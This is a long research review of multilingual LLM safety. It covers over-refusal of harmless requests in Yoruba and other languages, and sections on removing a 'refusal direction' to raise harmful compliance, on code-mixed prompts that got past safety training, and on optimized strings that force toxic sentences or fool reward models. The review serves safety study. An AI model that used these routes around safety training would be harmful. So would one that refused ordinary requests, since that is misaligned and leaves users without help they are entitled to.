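The West African benchmark has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Gemini's remaining refusals were selective. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, Gemma 2 from Google and Llama 3.1 from Meta. They counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

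The table shows their results for English, Hindi and the six low-resource languages. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% | 92.7% / 0.4% |
| Hindi | 66.3% / 3.4% | 92.7% / 1.4% | 67.0% / 1.2% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
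| Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 74.3% / 5.4% | 44.8% / 5.2% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 67.0% / 5.8% | 40.9% / 4.8% |
| Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 54.9% / 3.8% | 40.2% / 8.0% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |

Qwen refused harmful requests nearly twice as often in Yoruba as in Swahili, but it distinguished them from harmless ones less well. In Yoruba, its refusal rate was only 3.7 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with 13.9 points in Swahili. In Amharic, it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

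Gemma's results in Swahili are the best evidence of successful transfer. It refused most harmful requests and only 1% of harmless ones, a lower rate than in English. The amount of text online can't be the only influence on transfer, since the three models got such different results in the same language. Llama also refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, which has far more text online than Hindi.

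A model can have a low refusal rate without giving harmful help in all the other cases. Aziz and colleagues counted garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language replies as non-refusals, while other researchers count them as safe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that scored as very safe in Hausa before any safety tuning because it couldn't write fluent Hausa.

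*TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests for African languages, avoids this by counting off-target replies separately, as "deflections". The combined rate of harmful answers and deflections tracked the amount of text available in each language, though neither rate did so alone. Researchers found a similar pattern with ciphers: in many cases where models failed to refuse, they had not understood the prompt.

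TukaBench also found much more over-refusal than Aziz and colleagues did. Models often refused close to half of the harmless requests, and the researchers suspect the models were reacting to individual words that looked dangerous. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from a collection of everyday instructions, which probably contains few such words, so a model could do well on their test and still refuse a harmless question such as how to kill weeds.

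Models also differ in whether they refuse too little or too much. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, whereas Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages tested. A single multilingual safety score would hide this difference.

### How researchers measure the refusal direction

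These rates don't show why models fail to refuse. A model may not detect that a Khmer request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. To find out which happens, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token in a series of steps called layers. Each layer adds to the previous layer's result.

The usual method starts with a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Researchers average the activations for each set at a chosen layer and token position and subtract:

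r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

Suppose activations contained two numbers instead of thousands. If the activations for harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and those for harmless requests averaged (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0), so the direction would run along the first axis. A request's score is how far its activation extends in that direction.

A difference between two averages may have nothing to do with refusal, so researchers also test whether changing it affects what the model does. They can remove the direction from an activation x, or add more of it:

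- Removal: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂
- Addition: x′ = x + αr

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and α sets how much to add. In the two-number example, removing the direction turns an activation of (4, 7) into (0, 7). If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, the direction helps cause refusals.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected such differences from many layers and positions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most. They tested machine translations of the same requests in 14 languages.

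Removing the English refusal direction sharply increased harmful compliance in the other languages. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai had about the same effect, usually raising compliance to 90% or more. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 already complied with 57% of harmful requests. Removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that languages in which a model reliably refuses share one refusal direction.

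This explains how English safety training can affect Thai even if few training examples are in Thai. But it doesn't explain the failures in Yoruba, where a request can fail to trigger a working refusal mechanism strongly enough.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on a larger Qwen model with three more languages. Belarusian is close to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is a form of Persian written in Cyrillic. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Removing the English refusal direction raised all four rates to at least 97%, so even the few refusals in Tajik seem to depend on that direction.

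Directions from the weaker languages didn't transfer as well. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, but removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. The Tajik direction must therefore partly overlap with whatever produces refusals in those languages. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusals in any language, which is a little too strong for Tajik.

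The results are probably weak partly because the model rarely refuses in Bashkir or Tajik. The difference between harmful and harmless requests may then reflect their topics more than the model's tendency to refuse. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping harmful examples that the model wasn't inclined to refuse.

### Do models miss the harm or fail to act on it?

Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English mainly to the activations for harmful and harmless requests being too close together. Aziz and colleagues tested this by combining examples from ten high-resource languages into one direction in activation space, then checking whether harmful requests in other languages still scored higher on it than harmless ones.

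In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Even the weakest low-resource results were far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these results came from languages in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

However, harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 6, and harmful English requests score around 10 and harmless ones around 2. If harmful Khmer requests score around 5 and harmless ones around 1, the direction still separates them perfectly, but the model refuses neither. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, as this explanation predicts, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

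Aziz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations. They adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and used it to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, about halfway to the high-resource rate, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the models what harm is in six languages, so much of the necessary information was probably already in the models.

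However, the paper's results are weaker than its title suggests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so differences in vocabulary may explain some of the separation. A model that had learned only the Khmer word for "bomb" could still give many harmful requests a high score. The classifier also did worse on other tests where the harm was less obvious from the wording, such as those involving private information and misleading claims.

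There may be a third kind of failure. For Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but Qwen didn't refuse about 62% of the flagged ones. Qwen may have complied anyway, or it may have been unable to write a refusal in Amharic clear enough to count.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured the difference between harmful and harmless requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English difference it retained:

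retained signal = 100% × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

This depends on whether the two differences point the same way and on how large the second one is. Less than 10% of the English signal remained in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and in several the figure was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

A small retained signal can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose harmful requests score an average of 10 points higher than harmless ones in English but only 0.8 points higher in Twi, so Twi retains 8% of the signal. If scores within each group of Twi requests typically vary by only 0.4 points, a randomly chosen harmful request still has about a 92% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. Oppong and colleagues measured the size of the difference, while Aziz and colleagues measured how reliably the scores separate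 harmful requests from harmless ones, so most of their results are compatible.

The negative figures are harder to reconcile. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic. If harmful Amharic requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, their average score should normally be higher too, which would make the retained signal positive. But Oppong and colleagues found a retained signal of −7% for Amharic in Llama and −1% in Qwen.

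The choice of harmless examples may explain much of this. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues used separate datasets, including a parallel English–Twi collection for Twi and other collections for English, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. The differences they calculated between harmful and harmless examples may therefore reflect subject and style as well as harm. Repeating their calculation with translated harmless requests would show how much the choice of examples matters.

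The choice of layer also matters, because a measurement at one layer can miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the model. Oppong and colleagues report their main results at layer 16 for all three models. For Llama, Aziz and colleagues found that removing the direction had the most effect at layer 10. Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction had almost no similarity to it. The Bashkir direction resembled it more at layers 35 to 40, and the closest match for Tajik was at about layers 20 to 25.

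Oppong and colleagues also estimated that their models would begin a reply with one of a fixed list of refusal phrases only about 1% of the time. But a model can decline in many ways that aren't on the list. Aziz and colleagues read whole replies instead and found that Llama refused 39% of harmful Swahili requests. The two groups used different requests, but the 1% figure probably far understates how often models refuse.

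Overall, the evidence suggests that models use the same refusal mechanism across languages, but that requests in low-resource languages trigger it too weakly. In languages a model barely knows, such as Amharic for Qwen, poor comprehension and writing probably matter too. All of these experiments used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may represent more languages the way they represent English.

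### Unusual scripts and spellings

An unfamiliar script can cause problems at tokenization, before the model processes the text. Computers store most unaccented Latin letters as one byte each and Amharic letters as three. If a tokenizer has no entry for an Amharic letter, it can split the letter into its separate bytes. The greeting "ሰላም" has three letters but could take nine tokens, none of which means anything by itself. To reply in Amharic, the model also has to produce the right bytes in the right order.

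Native speakers who reviewed replies for Oppong and colleagues found problems that this fragmentation may have caused. Qwen answered one Amharic request in Chinese, and Mistral, another open model, repeated strings that weren't real Amharic words. Oppong and colleagues think the fragmentation probably also distorts their measurements of activations in Amharic.

Safety training can still carry over to languages with their own scripts. Gemma 2 refused 94% of harmful requests in Greek and Hebrew and 93% in Hindi, and it rarely refused harmless ones. Qwen refused fewer harmful requests in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, than in Burmese, Khmer or Sinhala, which have their own scripts. How much a model was trained on a language seems to matter more than whether the language uses the Latin alphabet.

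Tajik and Persian are largely mutually intelligible but use different alphabets, so they allow a rough comparison of safety training across scripts. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian, while Ivanova found that a larger Qwen model refused only 8% in Tajik. The models may fail to connect the two written forms. But Tajik also has much less text online, and the studies used different translations and judges, so the script may explain only part of the gap.

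*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh et al., 2026) looked for a more general link between tokenization and behavior. Across six models and 38 languages, it compared the average log-probability per token that each model gave to two prewritten replies, one agreeing with a user's opinion and one disagreeing or declining. Preference for the agreeing reply was 11 to 36 percentage points higher in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese than in high-resource languages. It also rose with the average number of tokens per word.

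That doesn't show that splitting words causes the problem, because the same languages also tend to have little training data. Some of the increase could also come from guessing. A model that understood nothing might choose each reply about half the time, which would look like a rise if it chose agreement less than half the time in English. But guessing can't easily explain why several models preferred agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics.

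Two of the models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M (which focuses on Indian languages), showed little of the gap in languages their developers had targeted. They agreed about as often in Shah and colleagues' low-resource group, which included Hindi and Tamil, as in the high-resource group, but much more often in languages outside their training. This suggests that better coverage can close the gap, though the improvement may not extend to languages that developers leave out.

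People also write languages such as Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters. In Bin Safi's tests of two such systems, Arabizi and ITRANS, models seldom gave specific harmful answers. But ITRANS follows strict rules, while people texting in Hindi with Latin letters may spell the same word several ways, so the ITRANS results may not carry over to everyday messages.

Mixing languages within a message can also weaken refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which mixed-language requests got past safety training 67% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4. That study's researchers built the mixtures as a test, but people in much of Africa ordinarily switch languages mid-sentence. A rule that treated switching as suspicious would mostly affect people writing normally.

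### What speakers of these languages get

The models also refused harmless requests, which is a problem for ordinary users. In the table, Qwen refused 40% of these requests in Yoruba and 0.4% in English, and Gemma refused 30% and 2%. Yoruba is an outlier among the six low-resource languages, and Aziz and colleagues don't explain why. But it has about 47 million speakers, so these refusals could affect many people.

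Speakers of low-resource languages can also get unhelpful replies. When Oppong and colleagues sent Qwen a question in Twi, it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof, a language of Senegal. In TukaBench, models gave more off-target replies to harmless requests in African languages than to the same requests in English. A developer who counts only refusals would miss these replies.

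Models can be less competent in low-resource languages even when they understand the question. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, accuracy on a set of math problems fell by up to 20 percentage points for Llama and 15 for Qwen in lower-resource languages. Users can sometimes check a math answer, but a wrong answer about medicine or food may be much harder to spot.

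Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hausa case in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b presented toxic local products as safe for people. Asking whether a product is safe is a harmless request, so the model should answer accurately or state that it lacks the information, rather than refuse. Tests made by translating harmful English requests are unlikely to find such failures, because the people who wrote the original tests may not know the products.

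Developers are also less likely to discover these problems. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. Low-resource languages had tests for only one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for high-resource languages. More than a third of the 219 languages covered appeared in just one benchmark.

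Attempts to close the safety gap can make a model less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues adapted an existing method that strengthens refusals by adjusting a model's activations. It raised Llama's refusals of harmful Amharic requests from 10% to 93%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 7% to 84%.

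## What do models do with strings that mean nothing to people?

Unlike a question in Base64 or Yoruba, a scrambled sentence or random string may have no right answer, and the most useful thing a model can do is detect that it has none. Chat models often detect this, but some then write tens of thousands of tokens anyway. Strings found by automated search look just as random to people, but they can make a model write a chosen sentence or answer questions about a passage that people can barely read.

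### Scrambled sentences

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) tested how language models used to sort text into fixed categories handle text that no longer makes sense. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically, so that "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept its original answer in 79% of such cases, with an average confidence of about 95%. Guessing would match the original answer 33% of the time.

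The study used nine ways of destroying a sentence, including reversing its words and replacing half of them with random ones. Crowd workers judged about 95% of the reordered sentences meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals. On the two-sentence task, workers chose the right label 77% of the time with intact text but only 35% of the time with destroyed text, which is hardly better than guessing.

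The models apparently relied on individual words more than on how the words fit together. A model trained only on shuffled movie reviews classified ordinary reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy, compared with 94% for one trained on intact reviews. But a scrambled review isn't always meaningless, because a person who sees "dull" and "lifeless" in it could guess that the critic disliked the film. Gupta and colleagues tested people only on the two-sentence task, where word order matters more and a confident answer is harder to defend.

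One of the two main remedies was to train the models to spread their probability evenly over the labels whenever the text was destroyed. Agreement with the original answers fell to 35% on average, though accuracy on ordinary text sometimes dropped by more than a percentage point. The other was to add an extra label, "invalid". Across five datasets, the models then rejected between 95% and almost 100% of destroyed inputs, and lost at most two points of accuracy on ordinary text. Both remedies used destroyed text in training. Three standard methods for making a classifier's confidence match its accuracy, which didn't use destroyed text, hardly changed its answers to such text.

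An "invalid" label would also suit a random string when a model sorts customer comments into positive and negative. A chat model doesn't need one, because it can write that it doesn't understand.

### Random tokens

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) reports that chat models typically respond to a string of random tokens by telling the user that it makes no sense. Cherepanova and Zou worked with LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, two families of open models from 2023, and don't report how often this happened. OpenAI's rules on unclear requests call for roughly the same reply.

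Newer models sometimes respond to such strings at great length. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sent random-looking prompts of 40 tokens to twelve models and measured the length of the replies. Most models usually gave short replies. In two of the tests, the median was 66 tokens for OLMo-3-7B and 386 for Nemotron-Nano-9B. But some replies reached 20,000 tokens, about 50 pages of English.

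The researchers made the prompts by drawing random numbers and converting them to tokens with a language model's vocabulary. The choice of that model affects which tokens tend to appear. The table shows the estimated share of replies that reached 20,000 tokens for prompts built with a small Qwen model and with the tested model itself.

| Tested model | Prompts built with Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts built with the tested model |
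|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

For Nemotron, the two figures differ by a factor of almost 60, although people would probably see both sets of prompts as noise. So a model has no single failure rate on random strings. Eshra and colleagues also warn against treating these figures as estimates of everyday behavior.

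The smaller percentages are also imprecise. When the researchers raised the limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, their estimate for Nemotron rose from 0.9% to 1.5%. The true rate can't rise with the limit, because every reply that reaches the higher limit also passes the lower one. The estimates do suggest that a reply that doesn't stop early will usually run to whatever limit the developer sets.

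Some models wrote that they were confused or should ask for clarification, and then carried on. Many of the long replies were extremely repetitive. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback for models that are uncertain about the next token, and one that tends to persist once it starts. Repetition is especially persistent when a model always picks the most likely token, as the open models did in these tests. Ordinary settings add some randomness, so they may produce fewer endless replies.

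The researchers also sent two commercial models the prompts built with the small Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of them, a higher rate than some of the open models. In nearly all of these cases it used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning, so a user would have waited a long time and received no visible text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the limit on about 0.03% of the prompts, but the provider's safety filter had blocked 73% of the prompts. If none of the blocked prompts counted as long replies, the rate among the unblocked ones was about 0.12%. A filter that blocks most random strings has nearly the same effect as a rule against unreadable input, whether or not anyone intended that.

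Random tokens can also appear in a model's own writing. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives examples in which a stray token, such as one in Tibetan script, interrupted the model's reasoning, which then continued mostly as if the token weren't there. This is mildly reassuring, but the report defines these episodes as brief and recoverable, so it excludes any in which the model didn't recover.

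### Glitch tokens

A model's vocabulary can include tokens the model has learned little about. A tokenizer's builders include strings that are common in their sample of text, but some of those strings may be rare in the data later used to train the model. Researchers call tokens that cause abnormal behavior, often for this reason, "glitch tokens."

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tests on 11.9% to 19.5% of entries. Counting any single failure is a broad criterion, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. The models couldn't even repeat 6.8% to 9.6% of entries, which is thousands of tokens in each vocabulary.

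Many glitch tokens are readable. When asked about "fort awesome", one model described a library of icons. When asked about "fortawesome", which is a glitch token, it described a game about building forts. A person would hardly notice the missing space, and nothing in the model's fluent reply would reveal the mistake. Tang and colleagues also tested 2,000 glitch tokens on each of five models, asking the model to copy the string, answer a question about it and complete code that used it. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

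The researchers' repair, which replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters, fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of harmful requests containing glitch tokens before the repair and 6.1% after it. The characters were identical in both cases, so only the tokenization can explain the difference. This is a clearer failure of the same-meaning rule than most results on ciphers or translations, where a model may have misread the message.

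The tests covered only open models. As evidence that commercial models still have such problems, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about GPT-6 repeating tokens endlessly and a forum post about strange text from Claude Opus 5.

### Long repetitions

An ordinary word can also cause trouble if it appears enough times in a row. Models that try to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Models normally give the first token of a text far more attention than its content justifies. Researchers call this an attention sink, and models need it to write fluently. Long repetitions disrupt the components that produce it.

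The way attention is computed could explain this. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of values from the tokens so far. At the first position, that average is just the first token's own value. Far into a run of identical tokens, almost all the values being averaged are the same, so the result is close to what that token would produce in first position. A component that uses this result to identify the first token would then also respond to the repeats.

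Yona and colleagues also found sequences without repetition that disrupt the same components. They designed a patch that fixes the problem without harming the model's overall performance. In this case, at least, it's easy to agree that a model that can't keep repeating a word should stop rather than change the subject.

*When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured how likely models were to predict a word after seeing it many times. In all 13 models, the probability peaked and then fell as the repetitions continued. The effect may be small in practice, since one model gave the word a probability of only about 0.1% even at the peak. The tests used only single-token words and didn't cover free writing.

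### Gibberish system prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that are unrelated to a task but raise a model's score on it. Most were readable, but in one experiment the prompts consisted mainly of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable clusters of consonants, with a little English about how to format the answer.

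On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with the gibberish prompts and 41% with the best of seven general-purpose prompts. This difference probably overstates the benefit of gibberish, because the search tried many candidates and kept those that scored well, whereas nobody had tuned the general-purpose prompts. A readable prompt that another program had tuned for the same questions scored 50%. Judging from the percentages, the test had only 90 questions, so the remaining five-point gap could easily be chance.

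The baselines may have been too low as well. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of the problems on a common math test, surprisingly few for such a model. If it was running out of space or giving answers in the wrong format, a short formatting instruction within the gibberish could have helped more than the gibberish itself.

Results for the smaller models were mixed. On Llama-3.2-1B, gibberish scored 29% and the best general-purpose prompt scored 40%. On OLMo-3-7B, gibberish scored 36% and the best general-purpose prompt scored 34%. The paper's comparison makes gibberish look better on both models because it uses lower baselines than those in the main results.

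Batorski and colleagues also looked for prompts that would make a model always choose option A. With Qwen3.5-27B, readable but unrelated prompts made the model choose A 99.7% of the time, and gibberish did so 56.7% of the time. They conclude that steering a model toward such a specific output takes coherent language. But a model that chose evenly among four options would pick A only 25% of the time, so the gibberish may have had some effect.

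These experiments provide little evidence about ordinary noise, such as a corrupted line in a system prompt, because the search kept only the gibberish that worked. But they suggest that some strings can change a model's answers without containing any relevant message.

### Strings that produce a chosen sentence

Researchers can also search for a string that makes a model write a particular sentence. Cherepanova and Zou did this for 200 toxic sentences, such as threats and insults, and for 200 sentences from each of three harmless sources. Each string was 20 tokens long. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

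| Model | Toxic sentences | Wikipedia | News headlines | Company emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 42% | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Toxic sentences were the easiest for all four models to produce, although one would expect safety training to make them harder. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that the models lack alignment for out-of-distribution prompts.

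Another possibility is that the toxic sentences were easier targets. For sentences of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B. For sentences longer than 22 tokens, those rates fell below 20% and 10%. Predictability seems to matter too, since the search almost always failed when the target was a random string. The toxic and Wikipedia sentences were the most predictable on average. If the toxic sentences were also shorter, they could have been easier to produce even if safety training still had some effect.

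The researchers also asked each model in English to repeat the same sentences, and measured the probability it gave them. All four models gave the toxic sentences a lower probability than the Wikipedia sentences after the English request, but a higher one after the optimized strings. For LLaMA2-7B, average perplexity (lower means more probable) was about 12 for toxic sentences and 7 for Wikipedia after the English request, and 1.6 and 1.8 after the optimized strings. The sentences were the same in both cases, so their length can't easily explain the reversal. The models' tendency to avoid repeating toxic sentences apparently didn't extend to the optimized strings.

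That does point to missing alignment, but only for these strings. The search looks for strings that make the chosen sentence as probable as possible, so for a toxic target it will tend to find those on which safety training has the least effect. Its results can't show how safety training works on unreadable input in general, and random strings typically got a harmless reply. Safety training may also be more reliable at preventing a model from helping with a harmful plan than from writing out a fixed threat.

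A better test would compare the same model before and after safety training. Cherepanova and Zou did something similar with a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search could make the original model write 66% of 60 sentences about the books, but it could make the retrained version write only 36%. Training on ordinary text can therefore substantially change how a model responds to optimized strings, even if it doesn't remove the unwanted behavior. Safety training might have had a similar partial effect that comparing toxic and harmless sentences within one model could miss.

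Small changes usually broke the strings. According to the paper's introduction, removing one token cut the success rate to below 20%, while the detailed results give a failure rate of over 70%. Removing the punctuation disabled 97% of the strings. A string that reaches a model through a damaged file will therefore often no longer work.

Testing a model on random strings therefore shows little about what an optimized string could do. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) found an even larger difference in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Random strings scored higher than a reference answer 1% of the time, while optimized strings, which were just as nonsensical, did so 93% to 98% of the time.

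### What optimized strings have in common with language

The strings that Cherepanova and Zou found were as improbable to the model as random tokens, but they weren't entirely random. Those that produced Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the sentences themselves. Some of the failures also came close. One string was meant to produce a sentence about an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza, but the model wrote about an album by the Russian band Glintshake, so the string had evidently conveyed a topic but not the exact sentence.

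Models also process such strings differently from ordinary language. Kervadec and colleagues compared which internal units different prompts activated when two small OPT models retrieved facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds, such as human-written and machine-made. In the larger model, machine-made strings that look like nonsense to people retrieved the right fact 46% of the time, compared with 29% for human-written prompts.

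If an optimized string can convey a topic, it may also be able to convey a whole passage. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of short passages that two open models could translate back into English. They then asked five other models questions in ordinary English about the garbled passages, which described invented people and things so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

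| Type of question | Natural passage | Garbled by search | Shuffled, with symbols added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented subjects | 98% | 80% | 54% |
| Simple math problems | 88% | 54% | 27% |

These are averages for the five models that played no part in the search. Llama-3-70B answered 93% of the factual questions correctly and Llama-3-8B 63%, so comprehension varied a good deal. The search started from the shuffled passages, so the 26-point difference shows that the search added something the models could use.

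The garbled passages were still partly readable, however. One began as a sentence about a 20% rise in a company's stock price last week. Its garbled version still contains "stock", "last", "Inc." and "20%", along with "price" and "week" inside longer strings. A patient reader could guess most of the story, though perhaps not whether the price rose or fell. When Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of the search, the results were much worse.

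The models seem to have picked out the useful words and ignored much of the rest. Removing a word from the original passage usually changed a model's internal state more than removing an added token. The question also helped, because as a model read it, the model's internal representation of the garbled passage became more like that of the natural one. Without a relevant question, a model might not have gotten much from the garbled text.

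Duan and colleagues also used garbled text for training. They took 1,000 instructions with good answers, garbled only the instructions, and trained three models on the result. When their replies were compared with those of models trained on the natural instructions, these models won about half the time. Random tokens or empty instructions worked less well. Llama-3-70B's average score on a broad set of tests was 76% with natural instructions, 75% with garbled ones and 63% with random or empty ones. The answers were the same in every version, so the garbled instructions must have contained much of the information that the random tokens lacked.

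### Ordinary text in unusual tokens

A string can also look normal to people but be unusual input for a model. If all the pieces are in the vocabulary, a tokenizer could split "cat" in four ways: "cat", "c" and "at", "ca" and "t", or three separate letters. A word of n letters has up to 2^(n−1) splits, or 512 for a ten-letter word. Tokenizers normally use only one of them, so hardly any of the others appear in training.

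*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on questions from 20 benchmarks, with the words split at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of their usual performance the models kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some unusual splits even improved accuracy. The Llama tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, gives 8, 492, 079 and 913. This raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

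Models acquired this robustness after pretraining, mostly when developers trained them on example conversations. When given a question tokenized as single characters, models that had only been pretrained wrote misspelled nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model understand the text but perceive it as full of spelling mistakes, and that a pretrained model continues in the same style while a chat model has learned to answer in its own. The example conversations used only normal tokenization, so in this case post-training carried over to a kind of input it had never included.

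The benchmarks measured whether models could answer questions, not whether they would refuse harmful ones. The results with glitch tokens show that tokenization can affect refusals even when the text doesn't change, so a model could do well on these benchmarks and still be less safe when text is split into tokens in an unusual way.

### Meaningless to whom?

Gupta and colleagues called text meaningless when no label could be right for it, and they checked this against people's judgments. That standard works less well when models and people disagree. A model can answer questions about the garbled passage about a stock price, which looks like noise to most people. A model can also mistake "Fortawesome" for a game, although a programmer who uses the icons would understand the word.

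Some strings convey a message, while others only have an effect. If a string conveys a message, different models should recover roughly the same content, use it to answer new questions, and still understand most of it after a small change. The garbled passages did well on the first two tests. The strings that produced chosen sentences did badly on the third, since most failed after losing one token, whereas an English sentence can usually be understood with a word missing. The difference is a matter of degree, because even those strings could convey a topic.

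The same-meaning rule is a sensible default for garbled text that a model can still read. Treating the input as data is the better aim when a string affects the model but has no recoverable message, though the model may not detect the effect it is supposed to ignore.

An instruction such as "if you can find no message, say so" covers random strings fairly well, but not glitch tokens. If a model interprets "fortawesome" as the name of a game, the instruction doesn't apply, and nothing obvious would prompt a clarifying question.

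## How can the intended behavior be trained in or enforced?

Developers can train a model to follow a rule for unusual input, or build the rule into software around the model that converts, blocks or checks text. Training can change behavior on kinds of input missing from the training examples, but how far it generalizes varies between models. Domain certification sets a mathematical limit that holds for every possible input, but it suits only chatbots with a narrow subject and makes them reject some good answers.

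### Teaching a default answer

Training examples can determine how a model responds to questions it knows nothing about. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, which looks at fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on examples of a task. If the model knows about the subject of an example, it can learn to connect the question with the answer. If it doesn't, it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call this kind of answer a "blind guess" and expected models to give one whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

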